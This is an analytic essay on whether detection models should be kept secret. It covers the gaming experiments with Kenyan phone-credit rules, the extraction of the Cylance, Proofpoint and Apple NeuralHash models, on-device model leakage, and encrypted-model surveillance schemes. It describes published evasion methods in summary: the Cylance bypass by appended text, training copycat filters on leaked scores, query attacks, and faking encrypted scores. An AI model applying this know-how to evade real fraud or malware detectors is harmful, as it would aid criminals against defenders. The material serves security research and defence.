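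The experiment ran in weekly rounds. In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment and used their phones as usual. In other weeks, the app paid them for a particular behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last stage, it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for using the phone like a certain type of person, such as a high earner or someone who does well on an intelligence test. A rule with at most three features was used to estimate how well each participant fitted the type, and participants with higher estimates received more money.

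Some participants learned only which type to imitate and how much they could earn. Others also saw the formula in plain words, with sliders that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts. A week of unusual texting doesn't change anyone's income, so any change in phone use that raised a participant's payment made the rule less accurate about that person.

### Measuring the cost of faking a behaviour

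Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour by m units costs a person ½cm², where c is higher for behaviours that are harder to fake. If the rule pays β cents per unit, the person gains βm − ½cm², which is largest when

m = β / c

The experimenters could therefore estimate c by offering a known payment and measuring how much the behaviour changed. The table gives some of their estimates and the change the formula predicts for a payment of one cent per unit.

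| Behaviour | Estimated c | Predicted weekly change at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Each different person who texts the owner | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The order makes sense because texts cost almost nothing, while a person who wants more incoming calls has to get somebody else to make them. But the estimates are rough. When the researchers directly measured the response to text payments, they found about 25 extra texts for each cent of payment, with a standard error of 16. The values of c also depend on the unit. Measuring call length in minutes instead of seconds would multiply its c by 3,600, so an owner can't rank all features by c alone.

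People also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

An owner can run such an experiment without revealing a secret rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, points out that participants learn only that certain features exist. The owner can pay for many behaviours and never say which ones the model uses.

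Asking people to guess the costs would be cheaper than measuring them. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs was only 0.30. According to a 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, an income rule based on the guesses would still achieve about 80 percent of the improvement predicted with measured costs. The guesses did not improve the intelligence rule.

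### Giving less weight to what is easy to fake

An ordinary estimator chooses the weights that work best on people's normal behaviour. The strategy-robust estimator allows for their response. With a single feature, it minimises the average of

( y − α − β(x + γβ/c) )²

where y is the correct payment, x the person's normal behaviour, α a constant, β the weight and γ the person's skill at gaming.

Gaming reduces accuracy because people differ in γ, so a skilled gamer looks richer than an equally well-off person who is bad at gaming. If everyone had the same γ, all scores would rise by the same amount, and a lower α would cancel out the increase.

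A small example shows how c affects the best weight. Suppose that y equals x plus some random noise, and that x and γ are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. Apart from the noise, the average squared error is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴/c²

The first part is the loss from giving the feature too little weight, and the second is the damage from gaming. If c is 10, the best weight is 0.98, almost the same as without gaming. It falls to 0.59 if c is 1, and to 0.16 if c is 0.1. So the estimator still uses some information from a feature that is easy to fake, and an owner who banned such features would lose that information.

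The rules for guessing who was a high earner followed the same pattern. The standard rule came from LASSO, a common method that drops features with little predictive value.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Standard rule, cents per unit | Robust rule, cents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
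| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

The weight on texts sent fell by almost three quarters, while the weight on calls fell by only 13 percent. The robust rule also started to count evening texts, which are nearly as easy to fake as other texts, so it remained vulnerable to gaming.

### What disclosure cost in Kenya

The researchers measured accuracy by the typical error in the payments, in dollars. (They used the root mean squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily.) These are the averages over all the types that participants had to imitate:

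| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23 percent. If an owner switched from the hidden standard rule to a published robust rule, error would rise by 9.3 percent, which the researchers report as the cost of transparency. But the robust rule also did slightly better than the standard one when both were hidden, so for an owner who already used it, publishing it would increase error by 11 percent.

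These estimates have changed between versions of the paper. The 2020 version gave losses of 23 percent for the standard rule and about 8 percent for the robust one. The 2023 version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, gave 17 and 6 percent. The standard errors in the 2025 version are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the exact figures are unreliable. But in all three versions, the robust rule lost less than half as much as the standard one.

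Secrecy worked mainly because participants guessed badly. Among those who didn't have the formula, only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent among those who did. Participants who had to imitate high earners without seeing the rule seem to have sent more texts, although high earners send fewer. Lowd and Meek's attacker guessed much better without feedback, but ordinary email is far more familiar than the phone habits of high earners.

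Even though participants could see the formula and sliders, they gamed the standard rule much less than the researchers' model had predicted. The predicted error was $7.78, and the actual error was $4.64. Calculations that assume everyone will respond perfectly to a published rule can greatly exaggerate the harm, at least over a single week with $10 at stake.

The average of 23 percent may be too high for a typical rule. According to the 2026 appendix, the researchers chose types partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed clearly. This selection favours rules that are easy to game.

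Some of the rules would also have predicted poorly even if kept secret. Phone behaviour explained less than 3 percent of the differences in income, so a hidden income rule would have been only about 1 percent more accurate than paying everyone the same amount. Disclosing the standard income rule raised its error by about 4 percent. That increase could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, the disclosed rule was less accurate than paying everyone the same amount.

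Björkegren and colleagues also simulated regular retraining, using the costs they had measured. After about four rounds, the ordinary method did nearly as well as the robust one, but further rounds made it worse. When predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than it had before any retraining. Each retraining adjusted the weights to the previous round's gaming, and people then gamed the new weights instead.

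### How far this carries over to crime detection

Offenders usually have far more at stake than $10 a week. In the Kenyan formula, someone who gains ten times as much from the same change in score changes their behaviour ten times as much, which has the same effect as dividing c by ten. That would lower the best weight in the one-feature example from 0.59 to 0.16. A robust rule for serious crime would have to ignore most of the information in its easily faked features, so I expect publication would reduce performance by much more than 9 percent unless the features were very hard to fake.

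Everyone in the Kenyan experiment could earn money by gaming, whereas mostly offenders have a reason to game a crime detector. A model can correct for a shift in behavior that everyone makes by changing a constant, but it can't correct for one that only offenders make, because that shift makes them look more like everyone else. The average error would barely change. If one bank customer in 1,000 is a fraudster and disclosure lets all of them escape, the error rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, even though the model has become useless. A bank would have to count the fraudsters it missed, and it can't predict that number from the Kenyan percentages.

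In both countries, people could change a feature without changing what it was meant to measure. Kenyans sent fewer texts but stayed as poor as before, and Colombian officials rewrote answers about houses that had not changed. Some crime detectors, like the word filter, are just as easy to game. An owner who knew c for each feature could tell which parts of a model would be safe to publish.

Those values would be difficult to measure for crime, since few offenders would sign up for an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that market prices could sometimes be used instead, such as the price of a call for phone behaviour. A bank might similarly use the price criminals pay for a stolen account with a long, clean history.

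The Colombian case is the closer match for a detector that runs on an organisation's own records. The officials who cheated were the ones who entered the data, and an employee who wants to protect a client could likewise edit the client's records before a model processes them. Hiding the model makes it harder to know what to edit. Checking the data also helps, and a known threshold makes cheating easier to detect because people who know the threshold tend to stop just short of it. Camacho and Conover found the cheating because scores clustered at 47. Officials who had to guess the threshold would have spread their changes more widely, and the break in the scores would have been harder to see.

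People can also learn a good deal about an unpublished rule. The 2020 version of the Kenyan study cites an experiment in Indonesia by Banerjee and colleagues, in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people underreported owning one by 16 percent. They apparently inferred from the question alone that owning one might count against them. The Kenyan study also cites work by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak on the enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish in Chile. Stricter enforcement gave fish vendors more chances to learn how the inspections worked, and they became better at evading them.

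## Deployed detectors that were extracted or copied

The Kenyan fraudster with the 30 SIM cards learned how a lender made decisions without obtaining its model. Other outsiders have obtained the models behind commercial products or made useful copies of them. The best-documented cases come from researchers who published their findings.

### An antivirus model on customers' computers

Cylance, an antivirus company owned by BlackBerry, relied mainly on a neural network to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. It kept the network's workings confidential, but the product ran on customers' computers, so every customer had a copy of it. In 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered the product and worked out which properties of a file influenced its score. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple'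 bypass*, analysing the product, bypassing it and writing the blog post took them about a week.

The model strongly favoured files that resembled one popular program. SC Media attributes this to an exception Cylance's programmers had made for that program, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Adding the right text to malware could make it pass as harmless without changing what it did. The bypass worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 percent of a larger set of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official vulnerability note, gives a success rate of about 85 percent, compared with 50 percent in Cylance's own tests. It warns that even unsophisticated attackers could use the bypass, but doesn't mention any who did.

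*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) calls this a rediscovery of the good word attack on spam filters. Anyone who had read the spam research could have guessed that such an attack might work on Cylance, but finding the right text was much easier with a copy of the product.

Skylight published its findings on 18 July without warning Cylance, because Ashkenazy and Zini didn't consider the problem a software vulnerability. By 21 July Cylance had a patch, which it installed automatically. The patch checked for tampering, detected when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected it to stop the published bypass, but thought attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features. If a criminal had done the same week's work and kept it secret,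 Cylance would have had no reason to make these changes.

### Spam scores in email headers

Proofpoint's spam filter was copied without being taken apart. The company filters email for other organisations, and its product wrote scores into each message's header, the technical information that most readers never see. Customers used the scores to check how the filter was working, but some undeliverable messages went back to their senders with the scores attached.

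NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in a public database of security flaws, records that anyone who collected such scores could train a copycat model and use it to write emails that scored well. The entry covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019. Neither NIST nor Proofpoint says how long the copying took or mentions any criminal who used the method.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the problem as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said the copied score was an intermediate result that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that separate systems looked for malware. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a newer engine that scored messages differently for each recipient.

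The newer engine is the strongest of these defences, because scores collected from one mailbox may not apply to another. Frequent rule updates help less if the new rules still penalise the same features of spam. Using the score only as an intermediate step also gives limited protection, because an email that scores well may have a better chance of passing the whole filter.

The leak was easy to stop. Proofpoint told customers how to prevent the returned messages, and said they could also remove the scores from headers without making the filter less effective. Without the scores, an evader would have to learn from whether each message arrived, which can take far more queries.

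### Apple's image-matching algorithm

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, against a database of known child abuse images. Part of the check would run on the user's phone, using NeuralHash, an algorithm that gives copies of the same picture the same short code. NeuralHash could only test whether two pictures were the same and had not learned to recognise abuse images, so it was not strictly a detection model. But like a detector, it had to run on devices whose owners might want to evade it.

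On 18 August, before the system launched, a developer calling himself Asuhariet Ygvar announced that he had extracted NeuralHash from an existing version of the iPhone's software. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported Apple's reply that the extracted NeuralHash was a generic version and not the final one. The public argument that followed was mostly about whether the system might accuse innocent people, rather than whether offenders could evade it.

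Apple had not relied on keeping NeuralHash secret, so the recovery exposed less than it might seem. Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) said that researchers would be able to inspect the algorithm and the match threshold, initially 30, on any phone. The database was encrypted, and phones could not determine which photos matched. Apple also planned a second, independent check on its own servers, followed by human review. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, therefore called the news unsurprising and said it changed little.

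Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). In a letter to a child safety group, Apple (2023) said it saw no practical way to scan photos without endangering users' security and privacy, and that governments might demand searches for other content. Apple doesn't mention the recovery of NeuralHash in the letter, so there is little basis for saying that the recovery ended the plan.

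### Why models on phones are hard to hide

An app can encrypt its stored model, but with ordinary encryption it has to decrypt the model before using it. The phone's owner controls the memory that holds the decrypted copy.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, studied how well app makers protected the models in their apps. Among 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores, they found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. In 602 of these, or 41 percent, the models were unencrypted, so anyone who downloaded and unpacked the app could read them.

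The researchers then looked at 82 encrypted models, using deliberately simple tools. They got 29 running and recovered 18 of those, or 62 percent. Many of the others were in banking and loan apps that required a local phone number or bank account, so the researchers could not get far enough to test the encryption. Because app makers often buy models from the same suppliers, the 18 recovered models affected 347 apps. One model, which checks that a camera sees a live person rather than a photograph, appeared in 81 apps.

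One of the apps was a malware detector. Its developer had left the model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features it used, apparently assuming that the model would be useless without the list. Sun and colleagues also recovered the list.

Of the 12 major companies contacted, five replied. One hadn't known that its models could leak, and another hadn't realised what a leak could do. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these companies was waiting for better hardware.

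Later studies suggest that the problem has persisted. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. In November 2026, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues) examined 1,137 model files from Apple's own operating systems and found readable parameters in 368. Most of these models do jobs other than detection, such as predicting when a battery will finish charging, but Apple's text message filters also run on the device. Even the thresholds for the American English filter were in a readable file.

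The researchers still couldn't find the component of that filter that converts a message into the numbers the network reads, so they had to test the network with an invented replacement. The filters for Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese accept ordinary text, so the researchers could run them directly.

Agyemang and colleagues reported three other problems to Apple, which declined to treat them as security vulnerabilities. They didn't report that the parameters were readable, so Apple's response doesn't show whether it considers that a problem. Apple may not regard the filters as secret. The filters mainly separate advertising from other messages, and they labelled eight or nine of ten invented, undisguised phishing messages as ordinary transactional ones, so a fraudster would gain little by studying them.

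Apple also reuses its models widely. All 22 model files of one type on the iPad were identical to those on the iPhone. Four of six text-filter files from an older iPhone running iOS 16.7 still shipped, unchanged, with iOS 26.1. Keeping a model secret until its replacement ships does little good if it is never replaced. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* calls even quarterly retraining a slow way to make an evader's knowledge outdated.

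### What obfuscation and protected hardware add

Developers can obfuscate a model by removing the names of its parts or converting it into program code. This makes the model harder to understand, but an evader can often run it anyway. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes an attack that identified common designs in compiled models with 99 percent accuracy, and concludes that compiling a model is pointless if attackers can still calculate its gradients.

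A stronger option is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of the processor meant to keep its contents from the rest of the device. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a device gets the model, or a key that unlocks it, only after showing that its software is in an approved state. The protection depends on the processor and its software, and attacks on particular enclaves have shown that the model's owner can't assume they will resist someone who has the device in hand.

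Enclaves are also slow and have little memory. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that many systems therefore keep only the sensitive parts of a model inside and run the heavy calculations on an ordinary graphics processor, which the device's owner can observe. *Amulet* (2025) notes that researchers later found serious flaws in several of the faster designs. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) points out that attackers can use public datasets and pretrained models to help fill in the hidden part of some divided models. *Hiding Directions* presents an attack that breaks ArrowCloak, a recent scheme for protecting language models.

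Many detection models are small enough that their owners might not have to divide them. Apple's text filter for Indian English, for example, takes up less than two megabytes. But even a perfect enclave would hide only the parameters. If the device's owner can see the verdicts, they can test as many inputs as they like, and without a connection to the model owner's server, nobody else can count the queries. Apple's text filters took at most 52 milliseconds per message on the researchers' test device. Lowd and Meek's attack would need roughly 20,000 queries for a linear filter with 1,000 features, which would take about 17 minutes at that speed.

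An owner could also give each device a different model, so that an evasion developed against one would be less likely to work on the others. The models would have to differ in more than their random seeds, because varying only the seeds gave Gmail's file classifier little protection against a determined attacker.

### What real attackers use

These cases suggest that a skilled person can obtain many detection models, but they don't show that criminals do so. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, that found no real incident involving gradients or adversarial examples.

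Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses a neural network to look for phishing websites. In July 2022 the network gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which then went to human analysts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the network's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

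In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, which supports the idea that attackers can often evade a detector without having the model.

Criminals can take a similar shortcut with antivirus software by using widely available tools to "pack" malware so that scanners can't easily read it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* considers this easier than attacking the model. It also reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and found that many were academic demonstrations or flaws that researchers had disclosed to the owner. It still makes an exception for models that ship to users, like Cylance's, because a motivated attacker can reverse-engineer them.

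Hiding the model may protect very little if simpler methods work, but criminals may also use simpler methods because the model is hidden. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients against such systems. One reason it gives is that attackers don't have the deployed models.

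Published models could help distinguish between these explanations. Magika was public while Gmail was using it, and the researchers who attacked it reported no criminals doing the same. This is some evidence that criminals don't need such attacks, but it comes from only one model.

The distinction between simple and model-based attacks can also mislead, because an attacker may use the model to find a simple trick. Skylight's bypass was simple to use, but finding it required access to the product. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker might try random changes and keep those that work instead of calculating gradients. Someone who has the model can do this without alerting its owner. So when an incident report describes a simple trick, we can't tell from it whether the attacker had the model.

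Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence can be worthwhile even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. They therefore don't dismiss secrecy as useless. They also describe Facebook's spam detection, where several layers of checks contribute to a decision that arrives after a delay. An outsider who can't tell which layer stopped a message, or when, learns less from each attempt.

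### Evasions that nobody records

The 9,000 phishing pages were ones the detector had classified with low confidence. They would not have included a page classified as harmless with high confidence, which is the result a skilled evader with a copy of the model would aim for. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their claim about real attackers.

Suppose 10 of 100 successful evasions used a stolen model and the other 90 used simpler methods. If defenders eventually notice 20 percent of the simpler evasions but only 1 percent of those that used the model, they would find about 18 of the first kind and most likely none of the second. Their records would look the same if nobody had stolen a model.

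Successful secrecy is just as hard to observe, because nobody reports on a detector that a criminal considered attacking and left alone. The Cylance case offers a little evidence of it. Ashkenazy mentioned that he and Zini had also tried to get a product from CrowdStrike, a competitor, but found it harder to obtain than Cylance's, which was easy to download. Restricting access seems to have kept them from examining CrowdStrike's product that week, although researchers can choose another target more easily than someone who wants to break into a particular company.

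An owner can partly fill this gap by examining a random sample of the items the detector let through, as *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* recommends. If experts check 3,000 random items and find no evasions, the owner can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. A service that handles ten million messages a day could still be missing almost 10,000 evasions daily. The method also depends on the experts recognising evasions, and finding one won't tell them whether the evader had the model.

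## Running a hidden model on other people's data: cryptographic prototypes

Homomorphic encryption lets a phone run a model without decrypting it, by calculating directly with the encrypted numbers. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of a private key can read it. A model owner could therefore send out an encrypted detection model, have it run on messages that never leave the phone, and get back the scores, while the phone's owner sees neither the model nor the scores.

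Trask proposed this in June 2017 as a form of surveillance that would invade only the privacy of criminals, and built a prototype using a set of spam emails. Two months later, N1 Analytics' *Distributed machine learning and partially homomorphic encryption (part 2)* (2017) credited a post by Trask and gave the code for a similar system. In it, Alice trains a spam filter on 500 emails from the energy company Enron and sends it in encrypted form to Bob, who runs it on his own mail and returns the encrypted scores. The filter makes exactly as many mistakes encrypted as unencrypted. Bob must not find out which of his emails are spam, a requirement that would be unusual for a spam filter but is necessary for detective work.

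### An agency that searches phones for pro-ISIS messages

Bowditch and colleagues worked this out for a government agency, which they call Big Brother, and a citizen called Winston Smith. Their system works like this:

1. The agency trains a logistic regression on messages from earlier investigations.
2. It generates a public key, which encrypts numbers, and a private key, which decrypts them. It encrypts the model's weights and constant with the public key and sends them to every phone.
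3. When Winston sends a message, his phone counts the words in it, combines the encrypted weights of those words into an encrypted total, and sends the total to the agency.
4. The agency decrypts the total and converts it into a probability.
5. If the probability is above a threshold, the agency uses it as grounds for a warrant to read Winston's messages. If not, the agency ignores it.

The phone only has to add up weights. The agency decrypts the total and then does everything that would be difficult with encrypted numbers, such as applying the logistic function and comparing the result with the threshold. The threshold never leaves the agency, which can change it without anyone noticing.

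### How encrypted weights add up

The simpler of the two encryption schemes they tested is Paillier's. The word filter can show how it works if its weights are multiplied by ten, to 20 for "wire", 15 for "urgent" and −10 for "meeting", with a threshold of 30. The agency chooses two prime numbers, say 7 and 11, keeps them secret, and publishes their product, n = 77. To encrypt a number m, it picks a random number r and calculates

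E(m) = (1 + n × m) × rⁿ mod n²

where "mod n²" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n², here 5,929.

| Word | Weight | Random r | Encrypted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wire" | 20 | 2 | 1,866 |
| "urgent" | 15 | 3 | 845 |
| "meeting" | −10 | 5 | 5,316 |

The phone gets only the last column. For a message that contains "wire" and "urgent" once each, it multiplies 1,866 by 845, keeps the remainder, and sends the agency 5,585. The agency decrypts this to 35 and flags the message. If the message also contains "meeting", the phone multiplies by 5,316 as well and sends 3,357, which the agency decrypts to 25. If a word occurs twice, the phone multiplies by that word's encrypted weight twice.

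Multiplying the encrypted numbers adds the weights because

(1 + 20n)(1 + 15n) = 1 + 35n + 300n²

and the last term disappears when the phone divides by n² and keeps the remainder. The random parts merge into a new random part, which only someone who knows the two primes can remove. To do so, the agency raises 5,585 to the power of 30, the least common multiple of 7 − 1 and 11 − 1. That turns the random part into 1 and leaves 1 + 77 × 30 × 35, up to a multiple of 5,929, from which the agency can work out the 35.

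The phone can't learn anything about a weight's size or sign from its encrypted form. It also can't find the weight by encrypting guesses and comparing, because the result depends on r. With r = 3 instead of 2, the weight of 20 would have become 75 instead of 1,866. An n of 77 is too small to be secure, since anyone can factor it into 7 and 11. N1 Analytics used a 1,024-bit key, which makes n about 308 digits long, and current practice is to use at least twice as many bits.

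### Accuracy and running costs

Bowditch and colleagues used 37,000 tweets, containing 44,000 different words, in place of confidential police files. Some of the tweets came from ISIS supporters, and the rest were only about ISIS. The model was 93.0 percent accurate with 1,000 features and 95.5 percent accurate with 7,000, but using 10,000 didn't improve accuracy further.

They don't report how many of the mistakes were false alarms, the number that matters most if each alarm can justify a warrant. Most private messages have nothing to do with ISIS and should be easier to classify than the tweets, but nobody tested that.

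The other scheme, published by Fan and Vercauteren in 2012, can also multiply encrypted numbers together, which more complicated models need. It hides each number by adding random noise, which grows with every calculation. If the noise grows too large, the agency can no longer read the answer. A larger setting leaves room for more calculations but uses far more memory. On the researchers' computer, the smallest setting took 400 megabytes and the largest took 20 gigabytes, which is more than almost any phone has. Raising the security level from 128 to 192 bits used up nearly all the room for noise at the smallest setting.

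A logistic regression doesn't need any of this. The smallest setting was enough for a model with 1,000 features, and Paillier's scheme, which has no noise to manage, handled all 44,000 words. With a 2,048-bit key, each encrypted weight is 512 bytes, so the whole model would be a download of about 23 megabytes.

Skryzalin, Goss and Jackson are more pessimistic in *Securing machine learning models*. They conclude that cryptographic methods of hiding a calculation's parameters are either not yet feasible or need an unreasonable amount of computing power, and that other methods can't stop a determined adversary. Their conclusion about cryptography seems too pessimistic for a weighted sum. It is fairer for neural networks, which alternate sums with steps that are awkward to carry out on encrypted numbers.

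### What an evader can still do

Lowd and Meek's attack needs a verdict for every query, but in this system the phone gets back nothing it can read. An evader could run a million test messages through the encrypted model and learn nothing about the weights. Bowditch and colleagues compare this to an airport metal detector, which dangerous passengers can't take home to practise on. The system is a big improvement on running an ordinary model in a protected part of the phone, because the owner can usually see that model's verdicts.

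The protection lasts only until the agency acts, because an evader can infer from a warrant, a search or a closed account that something exceeded the threshold. Someone with a supply of disposable phones could send a different message from each and see which ones brought the police. Such tests are slow and risky, and the agency can make them less informative by delaying its response or ignoring some alarms. If it responded quickly and visibly to every alarm, it would reveal the model's verdicts no matter how good its encryption was.

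An evader can also get around the model without seeing any of its verdicts. The phone has to know which word goes with which encrypted weight, so anyone who takes the software apart can presumably get the list of words. They can then train a substitute on public tweets, as the researchers did.

Faking the answer is even easier, because the public key is on the phone and anyone who has it can encrypt any number. Winston could alter his phone to send an encrypted −50 for every message, and the agency would see only harmless scores. Bowditch and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Winston can't disable the feature. But if he could be trusted not to tamper with his phone, the agency would have much less need to encrypt the model. The airport comparison doesn't hold here, because a passenger has to walk through a detector that the airport operates, while Winston operates this one himself.

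### What the phone's owner can't check

Winston cannot tell what his phone is calculating, because other encrypted weights would look just like the real ones. Suppose the agency encrypts weights of 1, 10 and 100 instead of 20, 15 and −10. A message with one "wire" and one "urgent" then gives a total of 11, and one with two "urgents" and a "meeting" gives 120. Each digit is the count of one word. With a 2,048-bit key, a total can have about 600 digits, so a single "score" could contain the counts of some 600 words.

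Bowditch and colleagues admit that the agency could include an encrypted function that returns the message. They argue that the agency wouldn't want to, because regulations forbid it and the agency distrusts its own employees. That may be true of some agencies, but citizens who believed their agency would refrain for these reasons would have less need for the encryption.

A design that revealed only whether the total exceeds the threshold would leak one bit per message instead of hundreds of digits, which would be closer to the bomb-sniffing dog. It would need more elaborate cryptography than Paillier's scheme, which can add encrypted numbers but can't compare them. Winston still couldn't tell what the model was trained to detect, so an agency could replace the pro-ISIS model with one that looks for organisers of a strike without his knowing.

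In *How Cryptography Could Enable Privacy-Preserving Surveillance*, Heston (2019) is enthusiastic about Trask's idea but warns that obscuring the process does harm if the algorithm is biased or inaccurate. She expects this problem to shrink as machine learning improves. Better models would raise fewer false alarms, but they wouldn't help people find out which model they had been sent.

### Encrypted rules and decision trees

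Companies that monitor other companies' networks face a similar problem. They need to see traffic that contains personal data, but they don't want to hand over detection rules that took years to develop. *Intrusion detection over encrypted network data* (Alptekin, 2020) describes a system that sends the rules to the customer in encrypted form. The system converts the rules into a decision tree and then into polynomials, which a computer can evaluate by adding and multiplying encrypted numbers. The customer evaluates the polynomials on its own traffic and returns an encrypted result.

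The encrypted rules were 99.8 percent accurate on two standard collections of network data, about as accurate as unencrypted tools. Checking about 4,000 records took 27 seconds, or about 150 records a second. A busy gigabit connection carries around 80,000 full-sized packets a second, so if each packet were a record, one second of traffic would take nine minutes to check. Alptekin calls the method practical, which seems right for log files or samples of traffic but not for inspecting all traffic as it passes.

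Much recent work aims to make decision trees faster. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a payment is above a certain amount, and each result determines the next test. These comparisons are hard to carry out on encrypted numbers, and a large tree has thousands. *Kangaroo* (2025) packs many values into each encrypted number so that it can evaluate large trees over ordinary internet connections. In *Silent Guardians* (2026), the model's owner puts a disguised tree on two cloud servers and can then go offline. The client sends an encoded version of its data to both servers, gets one message back from each, and combines the two into a classification.

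That arrangement suits a hospital that wants a diagnosis from somebody else's model. It has a serious drawback for detecting offenders, because the client can read the result and use it in a query attack to evade detection. The encryption would also prevent the servers from detecting that the submitted items were nearly identical.

### Apple's hidden list

Apple's 2021 plan to check photos hid a list of known abuse images instead of a model. It relied on private set intersection, a family of methods for finding the items that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, explain how it would have worked. In slightly simplified form:

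1. Apple chooses a secret number α. It turns the code x of each known image into a point H(x) on an elliptic curve, multiplies the point by α, and puts the results in a table whose empty places it fills with random points. Phones receive the table in a software update, along with L = αG, where G is a public point.
2. For a photo with code y, the phone looks up the point P in the place where y would be if it were on the list. It picks random numbers β and γ and calculates Q = βH(y) + γG and S = βP + γL.
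3. The phone uses S as a key to encrypt some information about the photo, and sends this to Apple together with Q.
4. Apple calculates αQ and tries it as the key.

If the photo is on the list, P equals αH(y). Then S = αβH(y) + αγG, which is αQ, so Apple's key works. If the photo isn't on the list, αQ doesn't match S, and Apple can't read what the phone sent. The phone can't determine whether the photo is on the list, because it can't distinguish a real entry in the table from a random one.

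A match doesn't immediately reveal the photo either. Apple finds a second locked package inside the first, along with one share of the key that opens it. Apple needs more than a threshold number of shares to reconstruct the key, just as it takes at least two points to determine a straight line. Phones also send some fake matches, so Apple can't be sure how many real matches someone below the threshold has.

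Bhowmick and colleagues require the protocol to reveal nothing about the outcome to the phone, since a user could otherwise add test images and see whether the number of matches changed. The encrypted word filter uses the same defence against query attacks. Bhowmick and colleagues also accept that the protocol can't force anyone to take part honestly, because a user can always keep photos away from it.

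The list was hidden, but NeuralHash, the function that turned photos into codes, was on every phone, and a developer found a version of it there. An offender could therefore change a picture until its code changed, without knowing whether the original was on the list. Hiding the list mainly kept offenders from finding out which of their pictures were already known and sorting their collections accordingly.

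The approach only looks for copies of known images, so it needs much less computation than running an encrypted classifier. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) presented a similar system for encrypted messages shortly before Apple's announcement. Its protocols can hide both the list and the matches from users. Kulshrestha and Mayer consider the protocols practical for phones, with a small additional risk of missing images.

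### What Apple's proofs left out

Critics of Apple's design objected to the system around the cryptography, but few disputed the mathematics. *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* (Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, 2026) shows how Apple's cryptographers could have found most of these objections themselves. The paper traces where every piece of data in the system came from and marks which steps the cryptography guaranteed and which depended on trust.

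Users had to trust that the list contained only abuse images, because no technical measure enforced this. A government could have pressed Apple to add political images, or a rogue employee could have secretly added others. Apple could also have hidden extra entries among the table's random points. Bhowmick and colleagues had noted this and suggested that a third party who knew the list could certify the table, but Apple relied on measures outside the protocol instead.

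The protocol also didn't ensure that all phones got the same list. In its threat model review, Apple promised to publish a fingerprint of the encrypted table, which users could compare with the one on their phones. This would have made it harder to send a different list to one dissident, but users couldn't have told from the fingerprint whether the common list was acceptable. Canetti and colleagues add that Apple never specified how the audits it had suggested would work.

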